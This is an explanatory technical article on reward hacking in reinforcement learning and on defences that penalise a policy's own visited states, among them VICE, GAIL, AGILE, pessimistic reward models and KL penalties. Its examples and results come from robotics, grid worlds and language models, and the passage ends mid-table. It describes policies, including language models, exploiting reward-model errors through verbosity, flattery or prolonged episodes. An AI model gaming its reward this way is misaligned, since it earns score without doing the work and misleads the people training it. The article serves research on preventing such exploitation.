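# Penalising a policy's own visited states to prevent exploitation of a learned reward

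## Why policies exploit learned rewards, and how a penalty on visited states works

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. For example, a robot's policy turns camera images into movements. When developers train a language model this way, the model is the policy and its responses to prompts are the actions.

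For many tasks, nobody can write a good reward function by hand. Judging from a camera image whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box is a hard computer vision problem, and there is no formula for a helpful answer. Developers instead fit a reward function to data, such as photographs of successful outcomes, expert demonstrations, or people's choices between pairs of responses. This learned reward, or reward model, approximates the true reward, which is what the designers want.

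A policy can raise its learned reward by getting better at the task or by reaching outcomes that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking means exploiting these overestimates to gain learned reward without gaining true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists long-windedness, flattery and invented justifications among its usual forms in language models.

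*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no stand-in reward qualifies, because the paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a milder test, under which hacking has occurred if the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy. Under either definition, a better reward model makes hacking rarer but doesn't rule it out, so many defences also influence which states the policy visits.

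### Why optimisation finds the errors

Visited states, or on-policy states, are the states that the current policy produces. For a language model, these are its responses. An out-of-distribution state is unlike the reward model's training data. Early in training, the policy may visit mostly familiar states, but reward hacking becomes likely once its visited states are out-of-distribution.

Labels are expensive and, as Xu and Denil (2019) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, often cover only a fraction of the possible states. Elsewhere the reward model extrapolates, and its scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors might roughly cancel on a random sample of states, but optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which favours overrated states over underrated ones. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement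 Learning without Reward Engineering*, likewise observed that when a robot's reward is a success classifier, the policy moves towards states with a high predicted chance of success, so the errors it exploits are failures that the classifier scores as successes.

Selecting for errors in the learned reward does not by itself make true reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked through the simplest case, in which the learned reward equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Each extra unit of learned reward then adds Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) units of true reward. With equal variances, true reward rises half as much as learned reward, so more optimisation still helps. True reward falls only if something else goes wrong, and Gao and colleagues mainly blamed out-of-distribution failure. Suppose longer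 answers are always better in the training data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and it keeps doing so for answers far longer than any it was trained on, where extra length no longer helps.

Their experiment replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, and they then optimised language models against the smaller ones. True reward, as the gold model measured it, rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the curve was close to

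R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting one (it is the square root of the KL divergence, explained below). The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later damage. True reward peaks at d = α/2β, and past d = α/β the policy is worse than when it started. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Collecting more labels in advance raises true reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward that the data could support grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting policy that the designers allow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log M, so by this law 500 times as many labels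 give about 40 per cent more gain. A reward model that scores well on held-out data can still be exploited, because accuracy on the distribution that produced the training data does not guarantee accuracy on the distribution that the optimised policy produces (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

### Three forms of penalty

The most direct defence is to label the states a policy visits as negative examples. Developers train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes expert or success data from the policy's own data, and use its output as the reward. If the policy finds an overrated state, that state joins the negative examples, the next update lowers its score, and the policy earns less reward for returning. VICE (variational inverse control with events), a method for robots, works this way.

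A second approach keeps an ordinary reward or value model and changes how it is trained, pushing its predictions down where the optimiser goes and up on the data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, did this for design problems such as protein sequences and robot shapes. In their setting an optimiser that climbs the learned function plays the part of the policy. Their training loss, with r for the learned function, is

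α ( E_μ[r(s)] − E_data[r(s)] ) + ½ E_data[(r(s) − y)²].

The last term is ordinary regression on the measured scores y. The bracket is the average prediction on μ, the points the optimiser reaches by climbing r from the data, minus the average prediction on the data. Minimising it lowers predictions on μ and raises them on the data, and α controls how strongly. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models by retraining the reward model to give the policy's own best-of-n responses a low relative score while still predicting the human preference data.

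The remaining form leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a measure of uncertainty from its output:

r_low(s) = r(s) − λu(s).

The uncertainty u(s) can come from an ensemble of reward models, which disagree more where there is little data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead trained a single extra network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is large on atypical responses, and they used that error as the penalty. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the reward model alone selected the best of n samples, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and was 81.1 per cent at 512 samples. Using a low estimate of a state's reward when there is little evidence about it is called pessimism, and the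 training loss of Trabucco and colleagues is also a form of it.

None of the three forms provides fresh information about the new state's true reward, as a human label would. A discriminator's negative label records only that the policy produced the state. The push-down term lowers a prediction without checking it, and an uncertainty penalty lowers the reward where evidence is missing without collecting any. Gao and colleagues considered periodic retraining on fresh human feedback preferable for this reason, but Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe new human comparisons as costly and time-consuming.

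Singh and colleagues put automatic negatives and human labels side by side in 2019. Their robot arm had 80 success images for each of three tasks. In the version with human labels, the robot made 25 to 75 queries per run, each time showing a person the state that its classifier rated most likely to be a success. The success rates, over ten trials per task, were:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Visited states as negatives | Human queries | Both |
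|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

With only ten trials, I would not read much into 60 per cent against 0. The way the combined version used people's answers is more informative. Every visited state already counted as a negative, so an answer mattered only if it was "yes", which added the state to the positive examples. The human labels were used to identify successes that the penalty would have treated as failures.

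### What density alone can tell

A short calculation shows why such help is necessary. At a state s, let p_data(s) be the density of the success data and p_policy(s) the density of the policy's visited states. A discriminator that draws equally on both sources, and that training scores by log-likelihood, maximises

p_data(s) log D(s) + p_policy(s) log(1 − D(s)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

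D(s) = p_data(s) / (p_data(s) + p_policy(s)).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this for image generators. D(s) is the probability that a sample came from the data. Quality appears nowhere in the formula. Consider three states that a policy might visit equally often (the numbers are densities, so they need not sum to one):

| State | p_data | p_policy | D | True reward |
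|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | high |
| Exploit, almost absent from the data | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | low |
| Real success of an unfamiliar kind | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | high |

The penalty removes nearly all of the exploit's reward, as intended, but it removes exactly as much from the unfamiliar success. Many methods use the logarithm of the classifier's output as the reward. On that scale, the familiar success earns −0.7, while the exploit and the unfamiliar success each earn −6.2. No adjustment of the formula can separate those two, because its only inputs are the two densities, and each density has the same value for both.

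If the policy cuts its visits to the unfamiliar success until p_policy is also 0.001, D rises back to 0.5. The penalty therefore pushes the policy to visit each state about as often as it appears in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in the ideal case, training ends with the two distributions equal and D = 0.5 everywhere. That is the right result for a generator meant to imitate photographs, but it is less suitable for an agent that could do the task better than its examples, or just differently.

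The formula assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity. A real network generalises, so an unfamiliar success that resembles the known ones may keep more of its reward than 0.002. It may also keep less than it should, because, as Xu and Denil warn, a discriminator can separate the two sources by irrelevant features such as lighting. To tell the exploit from the unfamiliar success reliably, a method needs information beyond the densities, such as a human label or an assumption about what share of the policy's states are successes.

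### The KL penalty

Language-model training commonly relies on a related device. The developers choose a reference policy, a trusted starting policy from which they discourage the trained one from departing, and maximise

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt and y the response. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses of the trained policy π. The KL penalty is thus a charge for giving responses with probabilities unlike the reference policy's. Ackermann and colleagues explain the purpose: the reward model learned from responses of the starting policy, so a policy that stays close to it stays where the reward model is accurate.

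The KL penalty also depends on a ratio of probabilities. A response that the trained policy gives with probability 0.5 and the reference policy with probability 0.001 contributes log 500, or 6.2, before averaging, whether it is an exploit or an improvement. In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the true reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Xu and colleagues argue that a single penalty on divergence can be too weak for some policies and too strong for others. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty moved far from the data and still performed well, so distance from the data is a poor sign of reward hacking on its own.

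### Three measures of a penalty

The first check is whether true reward stops falling, which requires a measure separate from the learned reward, such as human judgement, a larger reward model or problems with known answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run without protection, in which a language model trained on medical questions against a rubric of grading criteria. Its score on the separate measure peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the reward it was training on climbed to 72 per cent. A penalty that only slows training would delay such a decline, so a higher peak is better evidence than a later one.

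A penalty can pass that check and still do harm if successful states lose their reward. A false negative is a successful state or episode labelled a failure because the policy produced it, as in the last row of the three-state table. False negatives should become more common as the policy improves, since more of the states it visits are successes, so a penalty that looks harmless early in training may do harm later.

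The final check is whether the policy still reaches new states, since a policy that never does cannot hack its reward. Trabucco and colleagues note that if α is too large, the optimiser never leaves the dataset. How much harm this does depends on the setting. Yu and colleagues built their penalty by reversing the sign of a well-known exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states where a network's prediction error is high. An agent that can act and observe the result learns from unfamiliar states, so penalising them slows its learning. An agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot test its guesses, so avoiding unfamiliar states is often sensible. However, Yu and colleagues object that holding the whole distribution of responses close to the base policy also blocks slightly unfamiliar responses that are better.

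## Robot success classifiers that count the policy's states as failures: VICE

The discriminators that serve as rewards in robotics come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Small errors carry the policy into states that the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so the errors compound. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) instead trains the policy against a discriminator. The method, GAIL, needs no true reward and no further help from the expert once training starts.

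### Imitation as a two-player game

In GAIL, the discriminator D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair of state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon defined D the other way round, as the probability that the policy produced the pair.) The discriminator and the policy π pull one quantity in opposite directions:

E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

The discriminator maximises this objective and the policy minimises it. H(π) measures the randomness of the policy's actions, and λ is its weight, which Ho and Ermon set to zero on nearly every task.

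In each training iteration, the policy generates new trajectories, and the discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating them from the expert's. The policy then takes a reinforcement-learning step with the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which increases with D. Ho and Ermon limited the size of each policy step so that noise in the gradient could not change the policy too much.

At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing alone. What this means for behaviour depends on the policy's occupancy measure,

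ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later steps less weight. Against an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's, a distance that is zero only when the two are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes GAIL in these terms. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's measure acts exactly as the expert does.

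At that point D is 0.5 everywhere and every pair earns the same reward. The discriminator is therefore useful only for improving the current policy, and a different agent could not train on it later as a lasting measure of quality.

Ho and Ermon also saw a problem with matching the demonstrations exactly. Demonstrations are finite, so in a large environment they leave out most state-action pairs, and a policy that matched them exactly would have to avoid every missing pair. They chose a softer penalty and relied on neural networks to generalise. On the harder of their nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. It equalled the expert on a humanoid walking task where behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noted in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL could learn from as few as 200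 expert steps but might need 25 million practice steps of its own.

### Examples of success in place of demonstrations

A demonstration requires somebody who can perform the task through the robot, often by guiding the arm by hand or by remote control. VICE, the method in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), requires only examples of the finished result. It treats a task as an event, such as a block reaching its target. The user supplies states in which the event has happened, and VICE trains a network p(s, a) to estimate the probability that it has.

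The policy then maximises the log-probability of the event, in one of several versions. The ALL query wants the event at every time step, so it adds up log p over the episode. The ANY query wants it at least once, and the value Q of a step depends on the value Q′ of the rest of the episode:

Q = log(p + (1 − p)e^{Q′}).

The obvious way to learn p is to train a classifier once, on successes and failures, and then freeze it. Fu and colleagues objected that nobody knows which failures to include, and that an agent can learn to exploit the result. VICE takes its failures from the policy:

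1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Label all of them as negatives, including any successes, with the user's examples as positives.
3. Retrain the discriminator to separate the two.
4. Update the policy on the new reward and go back to step 1.

The discriminator has a fixed form,

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)),

and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) equals p/π, this simplifies to

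log p(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The first term is the learned log-probability of success. The second pays the policy for actions it seldom chooses, which keeps its behaviour varied.

### How an exploited state loses its reward

No count of visits appears in that reward. The penalty comes from retraining, which lowers p for a state as its negative examples accumulate.

The optimal-discriminator formula from the previous section shows how far p falls. Setting VICE's D equal to the optimum gives

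p(s, a) = p_data(s, a) / p_policy(s),

and the reward becomes log(p_data / p_policy), with both densities taken over states and actions. Take an exploit with p_data = 0.001, such as a camera image that the gripper blocks and the classifier mistakes for a success. While the policy visits it with density 0.001, it earns 0. At a density of 0.01 it earns −2.3, and at 0.5 it earns −6.2. Every tenfold rise in visits costs another 2.3, while a familiar success with both densities at 0.5 still earns 0, so the policy does better by leaving.

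Under the formula, frequent visits also lower p at genuine successes, so p is not quite the success probability that the theory requires. Fu and colleagues acknowledged a related flaw in an appendix. Their derivation treats the policy's states as uniformly distributed, but the negatives are drawn from the states the policy visits, so they are a biased sample.

If only recent states served as negatives, an abandoned exploit would regain its reward as p_policy fell, and the policy could return to it. Keeping old negatives prevents this. Later versions of VICE draw their negatives from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which Kostrikov and colleagues describe as a mixture of all the policies that training has produced. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents under different settings and got the best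 results with the largest buffers of negatives. They measured general performance, so keeping past exploits among the negatives for longer is only one possible reason for the result.

### Results in simulation

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with two other rewards. The first came from a fixed classifier that they had trained on the success examples and an equal number of states visited by a random policy. The other was the true binary signal, which paid 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs with the ALL query, where lower is better:

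| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: steer a point to a goal, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant: walk a four-legged robot to a goal | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher: push a cylinder with an arm, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on every task, though in the maze the results varied more between runs than between the two methods. The ant started 3 metres from its goal and made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. With the ANY query it ended farther away, at 3.93 metres. Reward hacking is a plausible explanation, because under the ANY query a single state that the classifier scores near 1 earns almost the maximum reward for the whole episode. But the five runs varied widely, and the final distance doesn't measure how highly the classifier scored the final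 states.

The true binary signal (last column) contains no errors to exploit, yet VICE beat it on Ant and Pusher, so part of VICE's advantage must come from easier learning. The binary signal stays at zero until the robot happens to enter the goal region, whereas a classifier's log-probability often rises gradually as the robot approaches. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-designed reward that used the exact position of the cylinder. In the maze, the binary signal was enough to learn from, and the agent trained on it ended closer to the goal than the one trained with VICE.

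The margin over the fixed classifier thus reflects both fewer exploitable errors and a smoother path to the goal. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to record how often each classifier scored a failure as a success during training.

### Human answers on a real robot

The original VICE was impractical on hardware because, according to Singh and colleagues, it needed millions of steps and, for images, around 50,000 success examples. Their 2019 version trained on stored experience as well as new experience. It needed only images of success because it sampled the missing actions from the current policy. Training on the real arm took between 90 minutes and four hours per task. With 80 success images per task, adding human answers raised the success rate to 100 per cent on all three tasks, as shown in the earlier table.

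Much of that gain depended on which states the robot selected for a person to label. In active learning, a system chooses the examples that a person will label, usually those its classifier is least certain about. Singh and colleagues tried this and got poor results, so they had the robot select the highest-scoring states instead.

When a person confirmed a state as a success, it also stayed in the replay buffer as a negative. The confirmation raises p_data for that state but doesn't change p_policy. With 80 initial images, one confirmed success makes up just over 1 per cent of the positives, a large increase for a state whose share was close to zero.

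The method gave similar results in simulation, with only ten success images and five runs per task. VICE alone learned to push a mug in every run. It failed to open a door in some runs, while VICE with human answers almost always succeeded. The fixed classifier and the true sparse reward both failed in nearly all the door runs, which again suggests that part of the benefit comes from a smoother reward.

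### Later robot systems

In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used VICE on a real robot arm that practised a task and then undid it, so nobody had to reset the scene. The last frames of each demonstration served as the success examples. They preferred VICE to GAIL because it lets the policy reach the same outcome with different movements, and a person's remote-control movements are not the best ones for a neural network that reacts with a delay. Practice raised success rates by 30 to 70 per cent over behavioural cloning. The classifier needed regularisation, which keeps it from fitting its data too sharply, because telling goal images from the attempts of a policy early in training is much easier than reaching the goal, and a very accurate classifier gives such a policy almost no signal to learn from.

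Singh and colleagues used an ordinary classifier, without the policy's action probability in the denominator. Orsini and colleagues found that including this probability hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Singh and colleagues used to learn from stored experience.

A year later, *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general-purpose software toolkit that supports hand-written rewards, fixed classifiers and VICE, which the paper presents as a remedy for states that fool the classifier. None of the three main tasks reported used VICE. Inserting a circuit-board component used a ground-truth reward, and routing a cable and moving an object between bins used ordinary binary classifiers. Each policy succeeded in all 100 trials after 20 to 105 minutes of training.

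In 2019, a fixed classifier produced no successes on a real arm. The 2024 runs left less room for exploitation because each began from 20 demonstrations, half of every training batch came from prior data, and a person could choose the negative examples. Luo and colleagues did not isolate the effect of any of these differences, but their results show that a robot can learn from a classifier that does not count all the robot's own states as failures.

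In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) at the company Physical Intelligence used outcome labels to train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each episode on the robot is labelled a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these outcomes to predict how long the task will take to complete. Actions that do better than predicted by a set margin are marked "positive" and the rest "negative", and the policy trains on both, with the marker as an extra input. The policy's own actions can therefore be marked positive when they do well enough. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

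Singh and colleagues considered labelling every episode by hand impractical because reinforcement learning needed so many episodes. The 2026 policy had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which probably makes labelling practical. One system is not enough evidence that robotics in general has moved from automatic negatives to labelled failures, and VICE is still available in SERL.

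### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Adding more negatives does not remove every way to exploit a discriminator, because some incentives come from the sign of the reward and exist whatever the discriminator has learned. Many tasks end early, when the robot finishes or falls over, and most implementations give zero reward from then on. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an agent may gain by prolonging the episode. The alternative reward, log D, is never positive, so an agent may gain by ending the episode quickly.

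Kostrikov and colleagues showed this with an untrained discriminator. It output 0.5 for every input, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and outperformed behavioural cloning.

They also gave a small example in which the bias leads to failure. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. The rewards −log(1 − D) are then 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator identifies the backward step perfectly, but the reward cannot fall below zero, so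 the step is not penalised and lets the agent collect 0.69 again. With this reward, a simulated arm completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations.

Their correction gives the end of an episode a learned reward of its own. After the last real step, the agent enters an artificial absorbing state, which repeats forever and which an extra input marks for the discriminator. The return from the final step T becomes

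r(s_T, a_T) + Σ_{t>T} γ^{t−T} r(absorbing state).

If the expert's episodes end and the policy's do not, the discriminator learns to score the absorbing state highly, and finishing becomes worthwhile.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argued for a simpler change: use log D − log(1 − D), the reward in VICE. It is positive when D exceeds 0.5 and negative below that, so in the example above the step back would carry a heavy cost. They compared the options on small grid worlds, with 20 test episodes from each of three training runs:

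| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Choose the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

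In the empty room, the untrained negative reward is enough to solve the task, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop accumulating negative reward. The red-door task has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode. In this task, the absorbing-state correction did no better than a random choice. The same absorbing state follows every door, and with γ = 0.99 its reward counts 99 times as much as that of a single step, so it can outweigh the difference in reward between the right door and the wrong ones.

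The neutral reward also has a weakness. Jena and colleagues' argument for it assumes that the discriminator already gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and an equally large negative reward for any other. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator distinguishes nearly everything the policy does from expert behaviour, so almost all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its episodes. This does the most harm in tasks like Hopper, where the agent is meant to keep going. The five grid worlds could not expose the problem because the aim in all of them was to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues' own algorithm uses both corrections.

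The bias also affects how to read earlier results. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, episodes varied in length and longer ones tended to mean better behaviour. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers added absorbing states. Much of its apparent success at imitation had come from the sign of the reward. Fixed-length episodes avoid the problem because the agent cannot change how long they last. Sharma and colleagues trained their robot with the always-positive reward, but each policy ran for a set number of steps before the other took over, so stalling could not prolong its turn.

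## When successful behaviour is labelled as failure: GridLU and BabyAI

Correcting the sign of the reward does not stop GAIL and VICE from labelling the policy's successes as failures. These false negatives become more common as the policy improves.

### Why the labels get worse as the policy improves

The optimal-discriminator formula shows when these false negatives do harm. Suppose that every expert episode succeeds, that a share s of the policy's episodes succeed, and that the policy's successes look exactly like the expert's. For a successful episode, the formula then gives

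D = 1 / (1 + s),

and for a failure it gives 0. As s rises from one in a hundred to one, D for a success falls from 0.99 to 0.5, and GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), falls from 4.6 to 0.69. Failures still earn nothing. The reward for success shrinks, but the policy has no reason to prefer failing.

This breaks down once the discriminator can tell the policy's successes from the expert's. Its demonstrations are finite, so a large network can pick out irrelevant details, such as the routes the expert happened to take, or memorise the episodes. D then drops towards zero for the policy's successes, where it already is for the failures. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) made this argument about GAIL. While the policy always fails, the discriminator can use success to separate the policy's episodes from the demonstrations. Once the policy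 is perfect, the discriminator can reduce its loss only by overfitting to quirks of the demonstrations.

### Discarding the likeliest successes: AGILE

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) had run into the same problem two years earlier in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. They wanted an agent to follow instructions such as "put a red circle above a blue square" without programming a check for each one. Their method, AGILE (adversarial goal-induced learning from examples), trains a reward model D(c, s) to estimate the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. The positive examples are instructions paired with example goal states, and the negatives are states from the policy's own behaviour, each paired with the instruction it was following. The policy receives a reward of 1 at every step where D exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

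To limit false negatives, AGILE ranks the policy's states by their current score, discards the highest-scoring ones and trains on the rest. The share it keeps, ρ, is called the "anticipated negative rate". At ρ = 25 per cent, AGILE fills a batch with 128 negatives by drawing 512 states and discarding the 384 that score highest.

The test environment, GridLU, is a five-by-five grid of coloured blocks that the agent can pick up and move. The main task had 990 possible instructions, and an episode counted as a success if its final state passed a programmed check that AGILE never used in training. With ρ at 25 per cent, training was stable and the agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes, averaged over five runs. With larger values, the agent improved faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping all the negatives had already failed in preliminary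 experiments.

A value as low as 25 per cent makes sense for this task because an agent that reaches its goal after seven of the 30 steps in an episode, and stays there, spends about three quarters of the episode in goal states. Early in training, almost none of the agent's states are goals, so the rule discards mostly failures, including the near misses that would be most useful for training the reward model, which is consistent with the slower start.

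At larger values of ρ, the reward model rewarded more states that were not goals. It seldom withheld reward from real goal states, even though some were labelled as failures; Bahdanau and colleagues put such errors below 3 per cent throughout. The mislabelled successes had brought back the overrated states that the negatives are supposed to remove, probably because goal states appeared among both the positive and the negative examples, so the reward model had to rely on other features, which failures can share.

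Discarding the highest-scoring states carries its own risk, because exploits also score highly. At ρ = 25 per cent, a state that the reward model wrongly scores highly could fill three quarters of the buffer without becoming a negative example. This was not a serious problem in GridLU, where the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5 per cent, but the best results needed more than 100,000 example goal states in a world with only nine kinds of block, which left few states that the model could score too highly. With 8,000 examples, the agent reached about 60 per cent.

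AGILE's reward model could also be reused, unlike a GAIL discriminator at equilibrium, which scores everything 0.5. In one experiment, the researchers made red squares immovable, and success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further against it, which raised success to 69.3 per cent.

A second task tested whether the reward model could recognise correct states that were not in its training examples. The agent had to build shapes such as a line or a circle from blocks. About 390 million states counted as correct, and the training examples covered 100,000 of them. People judged the final states of 200 episodes and found 58 per cent correct. The proportion was 92 per cent with four blocks on the grid and 24 per cent with eight, mostly because the extra blocks got in the agent's way. The reward model evidently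 classified many unseen arrangements as correct.

### Measuring the damage: oracle filtering in BabyAI

AGILE's results show that filtering helps, but its filter relies on the reward model's predictions. Żołna and colleagues measured the effect directly with a diagnostic they call oracle filtering. They used the environment's true reward to find the policy's successful episodes and removed those from the negatives. They changed nothing else, and the policy never received the true reward.

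Their environment, BabyAI, is a grid world with instructions in simple English, where the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. In GoToLocal, the agent must go to a named object. PickupLoc instructions also identify objects by location ("a box in front of you"), and in PutNextLocal the agent must place one object beside another. The discriminator takes the whole episode as input, and the policy receives its reward only at the end, which avoids the incentive, described in the previous section, to prolong episodes.

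The researchers first found how many demonstrations behavioural cloning needed to pass 99 per cent success: 125,000 for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. They then repeated the training with an eighth and a sixty-fourth of each set. The success rates with a sixty-fourth, averaged over three runs, were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Plain GAIL | Oracle filtering |
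|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | about 1,950 | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| PickupLoc | about 5,500 | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| PutNextLocal | about 3,900 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% |

Wrong labels accounted for nearly all of GAIL's failures on the first two tasks and more than half on the third. On GoToLocal and PickupLoc, they made GAIL worse than behavioural cloning, the simple method it was meant to improve on. Wrong labels did much less harm with the full demonstration sets, where oracle filtering raised GoToLocal from 98.7 to 99.7 per cent and PutNextLocal from 94.9 to 97.4. This fits the overfitting argument, since 1,950 demonstrations are much easier to memorise than 125,000.

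The effect doesn't depend on having many instructions. On GoToRedBall, where the instruction never changes, filtering raised success from 78.5 to 99.7 per cent with the smallest set.

Oracle filtering measures how much a better labelling rule could help. It is no use as a training method, because designers who could check every episode would use that check as the reward.

### Negatives that really are failures

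Żołna and colleagues proposed fake conditioning, a labelling rule that does not need the true reward. Suppose the policy is told to "go to the yellow key" and does so. Plain GAIL would label that episode a failure. Fake conditioning instead pairs the episode with a different instruction, such as "go to the blue ball", and labels the new pair a failure, which is almost certainly correct. The positive examples are still expert episodes with their original instructions.

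The rule has two weaknesses. The discriminator no longer trains on the policy's episodes with their real instructions, which are the pairs it must score, so its rewards may be less accurate. The mismatch may also be too easy to detect. If the instruction mentions a blue ball and the room contains none, the discriminator can detect the mismatch from the first image without learning anything about the agent's behaviour.

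Another discriminator remedies the second weakness by detecting finished episodes. It is trained with complete demonstrations as positives and the same demonstrations cut short as negatives, so it has to learn what completing the instruction looks like. Because it uses no data from the policy, it has no false negatives. The final reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

With a sixty-fourth of the demonstrations, fake conditioning alone reached 91.4 per cent on PutNextLocal, and adding the detector raised this to 98.2. Oracle filtering, which used the true reward, reached only 66.7 per cent, so false labels can't have been the only weakness of plain GAIL. Fake pairs probably also help because, once the policy is competent, many negatives are well-executed episodes paired with the wrong instruction, so the discriminator has to check whether the instruction and behaviour match.

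### A discriminator with no data from the agent

If the policy's data cause so much trouble, the obvious next step is to leave them out. In one variant, both the positives and the negatives came from expert demonstrations, the negatives again with wrong instructions. The table compares it with the alternatives on PutNextLocal:

| Training data for the discriminator | 1/64 of demonstrations | 1/8 | Full set |
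|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAIL: all policy episodes as negatives | 26.9% | 80.8% | 94.9% |
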